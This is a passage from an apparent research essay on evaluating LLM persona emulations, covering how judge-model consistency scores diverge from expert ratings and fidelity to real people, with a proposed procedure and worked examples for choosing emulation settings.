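The paper defines three consistency scores, but the training it reports rewarded only one, agreement with the persona prompt. On new conversations, this score rose by 58.5 percent for chat partners, 37.6 percent for patients and 20.6 percent for students. The paper summarises the result as cutting inconsistency by more than 55 percent.

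None of these consistency scores used a real person as the reference. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the 100 patient descriptions, and each student had one of 27 learning styles from educational psychology research. Human readers agreed with the judge model at least as often as they agreed with one another, which supports using the judge to measure consistency with a text but doesn't show whether the patients resembled real people.

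The untrained models' results show that simple behaviour can score well. When playing patients, the small Gemma 2 2B scored 0.98 for not contradicting its earlier replies, while Llama 8B scored 0.68. Abdulhai and colleagues describe Llama's replies as more complex and suggest a trade-off between richness and stability.

The training addressed a real fault, since simulated patients tend to recover from depression after a few sympathetic messages. Holding them to their description probably makes them more realistic at first, but it is hard to know how long a patient should stay unwell. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with people in conversations about depression, most of which were crowd-sourced or acted. Over 40 percent of the people were still telling repetitive, "stuck" stories throughout the first 16 turns, whereas the simulated patients began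 to leave this stage quickly at around turn 3. Training a simulated patient never to leave this stage would correct the early recovery but misrepresent the people who did move on.

Kim and colleagues later used their interrogation to test the trained model, along with seven other kinds of persona agent and 63 people. The two fine-tuned kinds, including this model, scored lowest, and none of the eight scored as well as the people. Five of the others ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, so the training may not explain the low scores. Still, the model did poorly on this test despite its large gain on another consistency score.

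### When judges reverse the experts

Judge models can also give better ratings to the version of a persona that experts find less realistic. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) describes a system that simulates patients for trainee therapists, using a structured account of each patient's beliefs, emotions and behaviour. Twenty mental health practitioners held sessions with these patients and with simpler ones played by GPT-4. They found the structured patients closer to real ones, with an average preference of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B then rated the conversations using the same questions, and their ratings favoured the simpler patients.

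The practitioners thought the simpler patients were too forthcoming. One said a session felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist." That openness may have raised the judges' scores, because a patient who explains their condition clearly is easy to match to a description. In a test of such matching, GPT-4 picked the right belief, behaviour or situation from five options 84 to 97 percent of the time.

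Another practitioner, who works with people in prison, said these patients tend not to use words for feelings. Tuning on the judges' scores would have pushed toward adding such words, which would make the simulated patient fit its written description better but resemble these real patients less.

Those judges were from 2024, and newer ones can do better. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rated 40 cases with simulated patients. Their rankings on overall quality correlated with those of nursing experts at 0.63 to 0.79.

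Judges do not always agree well with people, however. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain hospital discharge to simulated patients. A judge and physicians agreed on how good the conversations were overall but barely on how to rank them, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The physicians agreed no better with one another, at 0.21. Tuning depends on the ranking because the builder has to pick the best of several similar versions.

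### Judges of research

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of judges with researchers. Language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own papers, and the scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

Three judge models rated the hypotheses with the same rubric, and no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. Two of the judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists', by 1.1 and 2.3 points.

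Simpler measures, based on word sequences or embedding distance, did no better. When a scientist had rated two hypotheses differently for novelty, these measures gave the more novel one the higher score about half the time, as expected by chance.

These ratings concern the quality of ideas, and a judge might be better at recognising a particular person. But people often want an emulated researcher because the real one rejects proposals that others would accept. A judge that finds almost everything acceptable will struggle to tell an emulation that rejects the right proposals from one that approves every proposal. Asking judges about resemblance may not help, since the four judges in the *mimeo* study disagreed about which persona sounded more like the expert.

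*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took early versions of 26 research ideas and compared the researchers' own next version of each with a model's untested rewrite. A judge preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its choice depended on which version was shown first.

Letting the judge search the literature reduced its preference for the authors on novelty from 19 pairs against 3 to 13 against 9. The search found competing work for the authors' specific claims, while several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. The rewrites were also longer, which may have helped them. Li and Chen asked the judge about quality rather than resemblance, as many builders would. An emulation of these authors tuned to win such comparisons would often move away from the step they actually took.

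### People who change for good reasons

Even a perfect measure of consistency would penalise people for reacting to events. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may count justified changes as errors. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that allows for such changes. Each character has a fixed identity and a changing state of mood, sense of purpose and capacity for stress, each rated from 0 to 10. After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much the state should change. A promotion, for example, might add 2 to the character's mood.

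Each reply receives a score I for fitting the identity and a score A for suiting the current state. The overall score is

coherence = min(I, A).

A character loses points on A for repeating the same calm reply under growing provocation, and on I for abandoning their personality. In one test, an anxious, introverted character won a major award. With a fixed description, the model answered too confidently for her, while with the new system she was delighted but still unsure of herself.

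Across five invented characters and three language models, average coherence rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Most of the gain came from the mood score, which rose from 0.57 to 0.98. The advantage remained when two other models did the judging, but some improvement was to be expected because the full system had the current state in its prompt, while the baseline had neutral values.

The system also used the coherence score to correct itself, which produced a new way to score well without being lifelike. It rewrites any reply that scores below 0.6. In the identity score, a trait counts 1 if the reply shows it, 0.25 if the reply leaves it out and 0 if the reply contradicts it. The total is 0.4 times the lowest value plus 0.6 times the average. A reply that shows two traits and leaves out a third therefore gets

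0.4 · 0.25 + 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.55,

which is low enough to trigger a rewrite. Qi and colleagues say that an introvert need not act introverted in every turn, but this formula favours a character who displays every trait in every reply. The full system's average identity score was a perfect 1.

Separating identity from state is also harder when the emulated person is a real researcher. If a well-known experiment fails to replicate, one researcher may give up a theory and another may defend it, and the persona description may not show which the emulated researcher would do. A builder can find out by giving the real researcher and the emulation the same new results and asking both what they now think.

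Suppose the emulation shares all 40 of the original's views at the start, and the new results lead the original to revise 8. An emulation that changes nothing is still perfectly consistent and matches 32 of the 40 views, so its fidelity is 80 percent even though it missed every revision. Reporting fidelity separately for the revised and unrevised views would show this failure.

### A procedure for choosing settings

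It is safer to choose settings by how well the emulation predicts decisions that it has not seen. *Beyond Recall* (2026) draws the same distinction when it notes that a system can keep a persona's voice "without ever accurately anticipating decisions." A builder could proceed as follows:

1. Collect dated decisions that the original made without seeing the emulation's answers. Keep them out of the persona prompt, the searchable archive and any fine-tuning data, and prefer decisions made after the base model's training data ends.
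2. Ask the default persona the same questions and mark the departures, the questions on which the original disagrees with it.
3. Set aside part of the questions for a final test, and use the rest to compare settings.
4. Test each setting after a long stretch of ordinary work. Calculate agreement with the original separately for the departures and for the other questions, then average the two figures.
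5. Repeat the best settings with a placebo anchor and with a colleague's material in the same form. Reject a setting if either control does as well.
6. Subtract a penalty for copying.
7. Run the chosen setting on the final test once, and report fidelity and consistency side by side.

The average in step 4 can change which setting wins. Suppose the original departs from the default persona on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

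| | Departures matched, out of 30 | Others matched, out of 70 | Overall agreement | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default persona | 0 | 70 | 70% | 50% |
| Setting A | 6 | 68 | 74% | 59% |
| Setting B | 15 | 57 | 72% | 66% |
| Always the opposite of the default | 30 | 0 | 30% | 50% |

Setting A scores higher on overall agreement, even though it seldom gives the original's distinctive answers. The average is higher for setting B, and it does not reward a setting for contradicting the default persona every time. Some of the original's departures from that persona will be on questions where the original was unsure, so the builder should ask a few of those questions again.

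The final test matters because the top score among many settings is partly due to luck. Suppose a builder tries 20 settings on 50 questions, and each setting has a true agreement rate of 60 percent. If their errors are independent, the best setting will score about 73 percent. Settings of the same anchor tend to make similar errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller in practice.

For the copying penalty, let c be the share of eight-word sequences in the emulation's replies that also occur in the supplied material or in its own earlier replies. Let c₀ be the corresponding share in the original's recent writing, compared with their older writing. If B is the average from step 4, the adjusted score is

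B − λ · max(0, c − c₀),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. People reuse their own phrases, so only the excess counts. This won't catch an old verdict in new words. For that, the test should include some cases like the earlier proposal from a stronger team, which resemble an old case but differ in the fact that decided it.

Reporting consistency and fidelity together helps explain a result. High consistency with low fidelity means the anchor has preserved mistakes. If consistency falls while fidelity rises, the emulation has corrected early errors, perhaps after a consultation, and a builder who looked only at consistency would reject the improvement.

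### Working with few decisions

Few people have hundreds of private decisions on file, and those who want an emulation are often short of time. But some of the data may already exist. Researchers write peer reviews, assess grant applications and comment on colleagues' drafts, usually with a date attached. With permission and suitable protection for other people's work, a builder can keep some of these out of the archive and use them for testing.

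Consistency scores can still help to discard bad settings with little effort. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, tested simulations of 75 public figures and fictional characters. Each simulated persona rated itself on six traits, then chose what to do in 30 scenarios and answered 18 open questions. The team measured how closely the self-ratings correlated with this behaviour. They used the correlation to rank five ways of telling the model about a persona, and got the same order as when they used personality ratings from a website's users.

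This is the best evidence here for tuning without the original, but the five ways differed greatly. The best gave the model the character's name and traits, and the worst gave it only raw dialogue. Two re-insertion intervals would differ much less. A correlation also ignores the overall level, so self-ratings of 2, 3 and 4 correlate perfectly with behaviour scores of 3, 4 and 5. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their score establishes fidelity to a human. Using the score to eliminate settings that make an emulation incoherent would be reasonable, and the original could then choose among the few left.

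Training on people's ratings can also produce a better judge. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on scientists' preferences between hypotheses. In biology, it picked the idea that a scientist found more novel 69 percent of the time. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on about 61 percent of comparisons, although they were judging different material. A judge trained on a whole field's ratings would learn the field's taste, so the builder would still have to check it against the person being emulated on questions where that person and the field differ.

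When comparing two settings on yes-or-no questions, the builder needs the original's answers only where the settings disagree, because both settings score the same on the rest. The builder might run both settings on 200 questions, find 20 on which they differ, and ask the original those 20. Suppose one setting matches the original on 15 and the other on 5. If the settings were equally faithful, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. These 20 answers help the builder choose between the settings, but measuring how faithful either one is still requires a random sample of questions.
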